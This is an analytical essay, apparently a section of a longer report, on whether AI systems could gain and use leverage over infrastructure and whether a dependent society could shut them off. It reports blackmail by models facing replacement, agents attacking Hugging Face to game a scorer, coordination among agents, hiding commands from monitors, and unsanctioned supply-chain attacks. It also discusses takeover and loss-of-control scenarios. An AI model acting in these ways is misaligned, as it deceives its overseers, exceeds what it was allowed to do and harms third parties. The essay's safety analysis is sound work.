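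In this dispute, a company and a government used leverage against each other over an AI system, Claude, whose own behaviour came up mainly as evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the government showed Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation. The court's majority found that fear reasonable and did not require proof of a hostile motive.

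## What AI systems would need in order to use that power

The Pentagon won its appeal without having to show that Claude had aims of its own. A rebellion through infrastructure would require AI systems to have such aims, among other things. Sienicki and Sienicki examine six factors in harm by autonomous AI: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They warn against treating these as a checklist, because a single brief action by a system with little autonomy can do lasting damage. But using leverage takes more than one action, because the system has to hold its position while people look for a way around it, and other systems have to act with it.

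In a power grid, the requirements would look like this:

| Requirement | Example in a power grid | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that conflict with instructions | The dispatch system keeps control of power stations after an order to release them | Partly shown: agents break rules to finish tasks; a lasting aim of controlling people is unshown |
| Planning | It foresees what the engineers will try and prepares for it | Shown for breaking into test networks; unshown for holding out against people who fight back |
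| Access | It can send instructions to power stations, or break into something that can | Partly shown: AI has taken over laboratory equipment, but in real grids it mostly advises |
| Persistence | It carries on after engineers restart it | Partly shown: agents' messages outlasted the agents |
| Coordination | Dispatch systems in several regions refuse orders at the same time | Shown among agents from one company; unshown across rival companies |
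| Weak safeguards | Nobody notices in time, or nobody can stop it | Shown in tests with protective filters off; control rooms are largely untested |

### Whether AI systems act against instructions

The best-known experiments on this question are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), for which Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues had 16 models from several companies handle email at an invented firm. In one version, the emails revealed that the firm would replace the model that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict of goals, the models almost never misbehaved.

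The researchers had written the story so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have treated the story as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. This difference suggests that the behaviour is not only play-acting, but the runs in which the model took the story as real may have differed in other ways too.

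A year later, AI agents behaved similarly towards real people during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). To compare two practice networks, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

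Most of the 19 came from one long effort by a single agent, so the 19 are not independent pieces of evidence. That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent was trying to solve the exercise AISI had set. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but it also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI cannot be certain when the agent believed its targets were real.

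In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported a follow-up in which language models simulated the whole setting, so that nothing could reach the outside world. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people later install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to allow only listed, local targets. It often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

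Such conduct increased from one model to the next, which is evidence against the hope that it will fade as models improve, though Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The cases also come from more than one laboratory. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

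In the AISI cases, the agents broke rules to finish an assigned job. An AI system in a control room could start disobeying operators in the same way, even without a goal of ruling people. If developers trained a dispatch system to avoid blackouts, and an order to release some power stations made a blackout more likely, ignoring the order would serve the system's task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

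The largest incident so far took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

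The agents were trying to cheat. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to also read the record of their work and reject answers they had not earned. OpenAI had never switched on that check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues' account gives no sign that they were seeking control over people, although some did gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems along the way.

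The incident is much stronger evidence about coordination. One agent acted as an organiser and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents developed conventions for claiming jobs and vetoing one another's plans, though they sometimes conflicted. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the others. "Recruiters" sought out agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, according to the version of the report on the forum LessWrong.

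Even so, this large group never found the general-purpose cheat it was looking for, at least in the period the investigators covered. The agents also had a simple basis for cooperating, since they came from one company and faced the same scorer.

The agents were less consistently able to persist. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, reports that agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. OpenAI took offline the system they used and rebuilt it in early July, but within days agents had found another way to post messages. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every organiser of the attack that the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. On a smaller scale, AISI saw one agent leave public instructions that later agents found and used. Coordination can apparently outlast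 individual agents if they leave written notes, which makes restarting a misbehaving system less effective than it sounds.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. About 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined contained commands that an agent had disguised as other commands. All the disguises they found were small trials, and the agents' stated reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer, never people. But the investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying that if the model had lied to them, "we are not confident we would have detected it".

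Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, takes the most alarmed view. Writing for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Mother Jones also quotes her as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can measure that distance, and the incident provided much more evidence about some requirements than others. It showed that AI systems can coordinate on a large scale, which had been conjecture, but added little to what was known about their goals. The investigation's agreed scope also left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

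### Planning an attack, and already being inside

An AI system can get access to infrastructure by breaking in. AISI tests this ability with Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that takes seven steps to defeat. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the best models released by February 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three. Anthropic's Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but AISI noted that it got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside.

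The consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether AI models could attack real equipment in a laboratory version of a factory. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models met all eight objectives, including taking control of a robotic arm and moving it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the outer boundary to the zone that controls machinery. A person had to approve any physical action. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and set the objectives itself, so the perfect score deserves some caution.

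Defences also offer less protection than they did a few months ago. In a later AISI test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated office network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, one important Windows defence was off, and a set-up fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

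Planning an attack is easier than carrying it out. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three leading commercial models produced workable plans about nine times in ten. The best open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, did so 36.2 per cent of the time. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have.

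None of these tests measures what Sienicki and Sienicki call strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how others will respond and adapt when they do. Breaking into a network that nobody is defending takes persistence and technical skill. Holding a country's electricity to ransom would also require predicting what engineers, ministers and rival suppliers will do over several weeks.

An AI dispatch system that already runs a grid does not need to break into it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, consider where a system is used, what tools it can reach and what permissions it holds, as well as its skills. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough of all these to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a conflict of goals or a malfunction, so even perfectly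 obedient AI would leave some danger. They argue from theory and give no probabilities, but their argument shows why a utility should examine what it has authorised its own AI to do, as well as what a hacker's AI might be able to do.

### Four ways to use a position of control

The simplest way for an AI system that is already in charge to use its power is to withhold work. A dispatch system, for example, could stop sending instructions until its operators met some condition. The operators would know at once. As in a strike, the outcome would depend on how long they could manage without the system and whether other systems also refused to work.

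Sabotage means damaging equipment, data or software. For example, a system could corrupt the old dispatch program before anyone needed it, which would lengthen the substitution time. But damage gives the system leverage over people's decisions only if they think changing those decisions will prevent further damage.

An AI system may not have to carry out an open threat if people believe it. However, the threat reveals the system's goal while people may still be able to act, and they need some reason to think that giving in will end the threat. The models in Anthropic's experiment threatened one man's reputation, which is a much smaller threat than one against a city's water supply.

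In quiet steering, the system biases its advice without ever disobeying. It might overstate the savings from closing a manual control room, or rank its own supplier's products a little too highly, year after year. This requires only an advisory role, so it fits present-day infrastructure best of the four routes. It is also slow, and an auditor could find the pattern by comparing the advice with independent estimates. In the July 2026 incidents, agents altered records and deceived people, but the published accounts describe no attempt to make an operator more dependent on AI.

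### Christiano's and Karnofsky's scenarios

*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how AI systems could rebel without conspiring. He supposes that training sometimes produces systems that seek influence. While people are watching and can correct them, such systems gain influence best by being useful, so they behave well and people give them more to do. People find and fix the minor failures, which leaves systems that misbehave only in rare conditions.

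Eventually society relies on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or large cyberattack causes a few automated systems to go wrong. The disturbance puts other systems in conditions unlike any in their training, so they fail too, and frightened people make matters worse. An influence-seeking system then has more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate.

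AI systems might all stop cooperating at once, even if they have never communicated with each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that cooperating is worth 1 unit to each system, successful defiance is worth 10, and failed defiance is worth nothing because people shut the system down. A system then gains by defying people only if its chance of success exceeds 10 per cent. In normal times people would recover quickly, so the chance is perhaps 1 per cent and every system cooperates. If a crisis raises the chance to 20 per cent, every system has a reason to stop cooperating on the same day. People would have had no warning of this from the systems' long record of good behaviour.

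Christiano's scenario adds a motive to the shared causes and cascades described in earlier sections. A cascade requires only that systems perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions, which is common. The motive is the speculative part, since nobody has shown that training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake and wait years for an opening. The Hugging Face agents did change course together, with hundreds dropping other work within hours of one agent's discovery, but they were in constant contact and stated their plans openly in their reasoning.

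Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Training a model takes vastly more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system can immediately run a great many copies. If training took 10^30 calculations and each copy performed 10^14 a second (round figures that give roughly his result), a copy would use about 3.2 × 10^21 in a year, and the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for that long. Karnofsky compares this workforce to 5 or 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and expects its earnings to pay for more copies.

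He asks readers to assume that the systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, so the essay addresses only their capability. Counting the copies also overstates their power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that copies need hardware, energy, local information and permissions, and that they may coordinate badly and share the same weaknesses. Being identical could help the systems withhold work, however, because identical systems in the same position are likely to make the same choice.

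Karnofsky also predicted that AI systems would cause trouble in scattered incidents and that the world would keep using them afterward. The events of 2026 fit that prediction, but they would fit equally well with a future in which developers learn from early incidents and prevent later ones, so they are weak evidence for either outcome over the other.

### Rivals, short tasks and isolated equipment

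Sceptics doubt that models from competing companies would cooperate. If they did not, a utility could replace the systems that refused to work, and rival models might help to expose the plot. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies is no protection if AI systems have more in common with one another than with people. That is true if the systems are willing to coordinate, which is what the sceptics dispute. Bales suggests that the systems' willingness would depend on whether people have something to offer them, and whether they have better ways of cooperating with each other than with people. The Hugging Face agents do not show whether competing companies' models would cooperate, because they all belonged to OpenAI. Christiano's scenario partly avoids the objection, since systems that merely react alike to a crisis do not need to trust each other.

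Current AI systems also have short horizons. An agent works on a task for hours or days and then stops, and control of a country next year would do little to advance a goal that ends with the task. This is probably the best reason to think that the incidents of 2026 were not early rebellions. It is less reassuring about infrastructure, because a system that balances a grid has the same task every day for years, and anything that lets it continue without interference helps with all of that future work.

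The most practical objection is that operators often isolate the computers that control pumps and turbines from office networks and the internet. Attackers who used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against Mexican government organisations identified a route towards a water utility's controls, but Help Net Security reports no evidence that they reached them. In Booz Allen's laboratory, firewalls and separated networks slowed the models, though the models often found another route. In practice, isolation is often incomplete. Over about six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, though nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI. Isolation also protects only against outsiders, and an AI system that a utility has connected to its pumps to run them is already inside the firewall.

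## Whether a dependent society can switch AI off

The last defence against an AI system that already runs a utility's pumps is to switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an off switch is often practical and effective when the system runs on known machines. The switch works less well when the system's activity has spread across many machines and organisations, or when essential services depend on it.

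To switch AI off across a society, people would have to detect the problem, agree that it is real, find and stop every running copy of the system, and keep services going in the meantime. Dependence makes each of these steps harder.

**Detecting the problem.** A society that relies on AI to run its services will probably rely on AI to monitor them too, and operators who are out of practice may not notice signs of a problem. Even AI developers have gaps in their monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

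People want more proof that a danger is real when responding to a false alarm would do more harm. A company that would lose a day of office work can shut its AI down first and investigate later, but a grid operator that would have to black out a city would want stronger evidence first. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that the people in charge may see the need for a shutdown and still refuse, for economic, operational, political or psychological reasons.

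An organisation can decide in advance what to do when nobody is sure whether an alarm is real. TechSpot reports that OpenAI adopted such a rule in August 2026. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI can follow this rule because a mistaken pause only delays its research, but a grid operator without a working fallback would cause blackouts by doing the same.

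**Finding every copy** of an AI system requires a list of where it runs, and many organisations would struggle to write one. At nearly all the Australian operators in the interviews described earlier, staff used chatbots that their employers had not approved. Some AI systems may also move by themselves. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. Careful operators also keep a spare copy of an important system in a second data centre in case the first breaks down, which adds another copy to find in a shutdown.

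Stopping the copies of an AI system is usually easy once people have found them, unless the system resists. *Agentic Misalignment* and similar work have led some researchers to expect resistance, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that both the informal and the mathematical arguments for expecting it need substantial further assumptions and evidence. Even if AI systems never resist, a society may be unable to do without them. Stopping them also does not undo what they have done. If a dispatch system has ordered ten power stations to shut down, the stations stay shut down after the system is switched off.

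The obvious way to keep services going when an AI system is faulty is to replace it with an older one, but the older system may have the same fault. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers a powerful AI that would shut itself down if it could. Its developers' restrictions prevent this for a long time, and people come to rely on the AI. If a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, finally lets it shut itself down, older models may be able to do the same.

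### Why a possible shutdown may never happen

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* focuses on the difficulty of getting people to agree to a shutdown. In the sequels to Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, everyone cooperates when humanity briefly takes an interstellar internet offline to deal with a threat. The essay's modern example is a small team of researchers announcing that the world must turn off the internet for three days to avoid a disaster. Engineers could do it, but the American left and right have no authority that they both trust, and political leaders in the West, Russia and China would not all defer to the same experts. Opponents could wreck the plan just by getting some countries or companies to hold out.

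The essay gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting off all electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Herbert Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Hoover said in a statement that a power cut would be a great peril to life because water supplies, lifts and hospitals needed electricity, and he called the country's dependence on electric current a monument to Edison's genius.

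To show how many people a deliberate blackout might kill, the essay cites two accidental ones. It says the 2003 blackout killed up to 90 people and the 2021 Texas power failure about 700. Both figures are close to statistical estimates of how many more people died than usual. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated about 90 extra deaths in 2003 in New York City, but did not count the rest of the affected area. In Texas, the state health department counted 246 deaths related to the winter storm, most of them from exposure to cold, while BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 extra deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. An official count can miss deaths that nobody linked to the storm, and an estimate of extra deaths includes some that the cold would have caused even with the power on.

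The essay wrongly says the Texas grid went down for over two weeks. Federal regulators found that some customers lost power for as long as four days. The grid as a whole never went down, because its operator cut off millions of people to save it. These corrections make the example less dramatic, but a government would still find it very hard to defend a deliberate blackout that killed 246 people.

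The Edison example is weak evidence about emergencies, as the essay partly concedes, because it concerns a tribute to an inventor, which would not have saved anyone. Japan is a better test. Nuclear plants produced about 30 per cent of its electricity before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and by May 2012 none was running. Japan made up for the lost power by burning more imported gas and oil and using less electricity. A dependent society can therefore switch off a large part of its infrastructure after a disaster that everyone has seen, if it has more than a year to do so and other power stations to use.

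Japan also did not need everyone to agree on a shutdown. Its reactors had to stop for inspection about once a year anyway, and after the accident local governments would not agree to restart them. AI that runs continuously stays on when people disagree about shutting it down. A licence that expired unless a regulator renewed it would make AI stop by default, as the reactors did.

Waiting for a disaster as obvious as Fukushima might mean waiting too long. The essay argues that people will call a shutdown premature while AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity, even though a shutdown would be least disruptive then. Later the systems may be strong enough, but experts will disagree about whether they are, and hospitals and businesses will already rely on them. The essay calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, meaning something physically possible that nobody should expect to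 happen.

### Living in a state of vulnerability

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, is similarly gloomy, but for different reasons. They expect society to enter the "state of vulnerability" described in the previous section, in which a single trigger could cause a loss of control.

People may create this state themselves by giving AI broad permissions in important places, which Stix and colleagues call the human-led route. For example, a grid operator might let its dispatch system switch power lines without approval. People might do this because they misjudge the system, knowingly accept the risk because the system is useful, or fear falling behind competitors. In the AI-led route, the system gets around its limits and obtains resources or permissions that nobody meant to give it. A dispatch system that is only allowed to read data might, for instance, find a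 password that lets it send commands.

The trigger could also be what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, which does not involve the system's goals. Their example is a fault in early GPT models. The string "SolidGoldMagikarp" was extremely rare in training, and when users asked what it referred to, a model explained the word "distribute" instead. Nobody can prove in advance that a system has no faults of this kind, so Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control.

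The claim that loss of control will happen "eventually" assumes that the yearly risk does not fall quickly towards zero. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of losing control reaches about 63 per cent over a century and approaches certainty after that. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year because people keep improving their safeguards, the total chance never exceeds 2 per cent. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so we cannot tell from their argument which case is closer to the truth. Their definition of loss of control also covers both human extinction and disasters that people could contain at great cost, so even if they are right, the outcome need not be permanent.

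Stix and colleagues' account of "suspended" loss of control, where nothing has gone wrong yet, is more useful for thinking about shutdowns. Safeguards may be holding, or the system may still be gathering resources. People may be unable to tell which, so several quiet years would be poor evidence that a shutdown is unnecessary. Stix and colleagues recommend acting as though control could fail at any time, with constant monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to carry out, though somebody would still have to decide when to use them.

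### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the cost of a shutdown with the loss it might prevent. Let C be the cost of the shutdown, L the loss from a catastrophe, and p the probability of a catastrophe if the systems keep running. Continuing costs pL on average. If a shutdown removes the danger completely, it is worth its cost when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would destroy 50 years' worth of output. If a shutdown that prevents it costs 1 per cent of one year's output, the shutdown is justified when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000. If dependence has raised the cost to 20 per cent of a year's output, the threshold rises to 0.4 per cent, or 1 in 250. That loss would be several times larger than the fall in world output in 2020, the first year of the covid pandemic, yet even a small risk of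 catastrophe would justify it.

A shutdown might not work. If its chance of success is s, the threshold becomes C / (sL). With a 10 per cent chance of success, the threshold in the second case rises from 0.4 to 4 per cent. Dependence can therefore raise the threshold both by making a shutdown more damaging and by making it less likely to succeed, since there are more copies of the AI to find and more people who refuse to stop them.

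The low thresholds do not mean society should shut AI down at every alarm. A hundred shutdowns a year, each costing 1 per cent of annual output, would cost a whole year's output. The p in the rule is the probability of catastrophe given the evidence available to the people deciding. If only one alarm in 10,000 is real, p after a typical alarm is 0.01 per cent, and a shutdown is not worthwhile even at the lower cost.

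Disagreement about p can matter more than the cost of a shutdown. Suppose one adviser puts the probability at 10 per cent and another at 0.001 per cent. The first would recommend a shutdown even at the higher cost, and the second would oppose it even at the lower one. The twentyfold increase in cost changes the answer only for someone whose estimate lies between 0.02 and 0.4 per cent. A government might therefore gain more from better evidence about the danger than from a cheaper way of shutting AI down.

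OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about such a decision in August 2026, after OpenAI had paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. The companies had different models and safeguards, so they could both have been right. But an outsider would have struggled to tell whether they disagreed because of the evidence or because of what each stood to lose from a pause.

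The people who decide also rarely pay the whole cost or bear the whole risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown would cost an AI company $50 billion, and that its owners count only their financial losses. They can lose at most the company's $1 trillion value in a catastrophe, so their threshold for a shutdown is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. That is 250 times society's threshold of 0.02 per cent when a shutdown costs 1 per cent of a year's output. If the government promised to cover $45 billion of the company's loss, the owners' threshold would fall to 0.5 per cent, although the total cost of the shutdown would be the same.

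Politicians face a similar problem. If a minister orders a shutdown, voters will see the losses, but the minister cannot prove that the shutdown prevented anything. Waiting will probably do no harm, since the catastrophe is unlikely in any one year.

### The pauses and suspensions of 2026

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026, both times on its own initiative. The first time, it paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI said that stricter security for its research had brought "great cost and delays".

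The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company also stopped testing or running them with tools. According to The Tribune, training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times mentions any interruption for the public. OpenAI had stopped research, so it did not need to replace a service. It also kept using AI during the pause, with teams of AI agents looking for holes in its defences.

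The suspension of Claude Fable 5 affected the public directly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's order arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

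Anthropic complied with the order even though it thought the order was a mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software, but Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The government had legal power over Anthropic, so it did not have to convince the company that the danger was real. A shutdown therefore does not always need the broad consensus that *Takeover Not Required* describes.

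Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after 18 days, and customers regained access the next day, 1 July. Some approved American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

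Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but no published figures show how much work they lost. They could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and competitors' models such as GPT-5.5. When Fable 5 blocks a request now, the request goes to Opus 4.8.

The case is a poor test of dependence. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so nobody had let staff go or forgotten how to work without it. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into its intelligence work, took more than seven months to give it up. The two cases differ in other ways, including the deadline each government order set, but the contrast is what one would expect if dependence slows a shutdown.

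The suspension also showed customers a risk they might have overlooked. In InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia calls access to the most advanced models "conditional infrastructure". He points out that buying a model through several cloud companies does not protect customers from an order to the model's developer.

Future orders may be easier to give. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a government could cut off foreigners while its own citizens kept the service. It would then face less opposition at home, and most of the harm would fall on other countries that depended on the model.

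### Stopping one developer and stopping all of them

If one AI developer stops, its customers can switch to another, but if every developer stops, they can't. Suppose three developers each supply AI to 30 utilities, and each could take on 15 more. If one stops, the other two can serve all its customers. If two stop, the third can take on 15 of their 60 customers, and 45 utilities go without. If all three stop, all 90 go without. Stopping one developer might therefore cause very little disruption, and multiplying that disruption by three would underestimate the effect of stopping them all.

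A wider shutdown also needs more people to comply. If ten developers each independently had a 90 per cent chance of obeying an order, there would be only a 35 per cent chance that all ten obeyed. In practice, their decisions would affect each other. Each has a reason to hold out, because a developer that keeps going while its rivals stop can win their customers. But each may also be more willing to stop if it can see that the others have.

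Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* notes that the US government lifted its ban on Fable 5 just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests. American export controls could take Fable 5 away from users but could not stop the Chinese model from running. Fortune reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. Such tools would have to let each side check that the others had stopped.

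Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are even harder to stop. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from its own services and from the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft because it controlled access on all of them. Developers of open-weight models cannot control copies on other people's computers, and may not know where those copies are.

A government could try to switch AI off by cutting power to the data centres where large models run. It would not need the developers' consent or a list of copies, at least for models too large to run elsewhere. But data centres also host payment systems, hospital records and other software unrelated to AI, so the government would have to separate them from the AI first or shut them down too.

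## What AI systems still need from people

People could stop AI by cutting the power to data centres, but only because people still run the power stations. Data centres also need people to make repairs, produce new chips, and do the mining and transport that this work requires. Forecasters disagree about whether this dependence on people will end in ten years, in fifty or never.

### From the power station to the mine

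If everyone who works for a data centre or its suppliers stopped work tomorrow, electricity would be the first problem. Data centres draw power from an outside grid, which has power stations run by people and countless parts that can break, according to an essay on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. Much of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks for lack of fuel, repairs or control-room staff. Data centres have backup diesel generators, but they usually store only enough fuel for a day or two, after which someone has to deliver more. The pumps and fans that cool the chips also need electricity, and without them densely packed AI servers overheat within minutes and shut down.

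If the power somehow stayed on, the equipment would still wear out piece by piece. According to Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model in 2024, a system of 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them. Software restarted the work almost every time, and staff had to do substantial manual work only three times. But software can only move work away from a dead chip, and the data centre has slightly less capacity until someone replaces the chip.

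AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have to replace between 39 and 55 a day. GPUs may be able to run for longer than that, because companies often retire working chips when newer ones do more computing for the same electricity. If each of Meta's 148 faults had permanently disabled a chip, the failure rate would have been about 6 per cent a year, compared with the 14 to 20 per cent implied by a life of five to seven years. But Meta's chips were fairly new, and older ones probably fail more often. At either rate, AI systems with no source of new chips would lose most of their computing power within twenty years.

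Making a new chip requires a long series of industries. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) lists some: mining high-purity quartz, manufacturing silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and constructing the buildings and power sources the chips need. AI Impacts adds that each step has only a few important companies, in different parts of the world. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits.

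Those companies have suppliers too. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a network of linked organisations, from hardware makers and the people who label training data to the users of finished products. An AI system therefore could not keep a few chip factories running while the rest of the economy collapsed. It also could not learn the work from manuals alone. According to AI Impacts, engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found this knowledge difficult to copy.

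### Whether AI could survive killing everyone

The AI Impacts essay responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The essay accepts that AI might be able to do this but argues that AI would not have won, because with nobody left to run the grid or make GPUs, it would have destroyed the system that sustains it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches the same result in a mathematical model, in which AI that relies entirely on people to restore it after shocks cannot eliminate them without endangering itself. The result follows almost directly from assuming this complete reliance, so the model makes the argument more precise but no more likely to be true.

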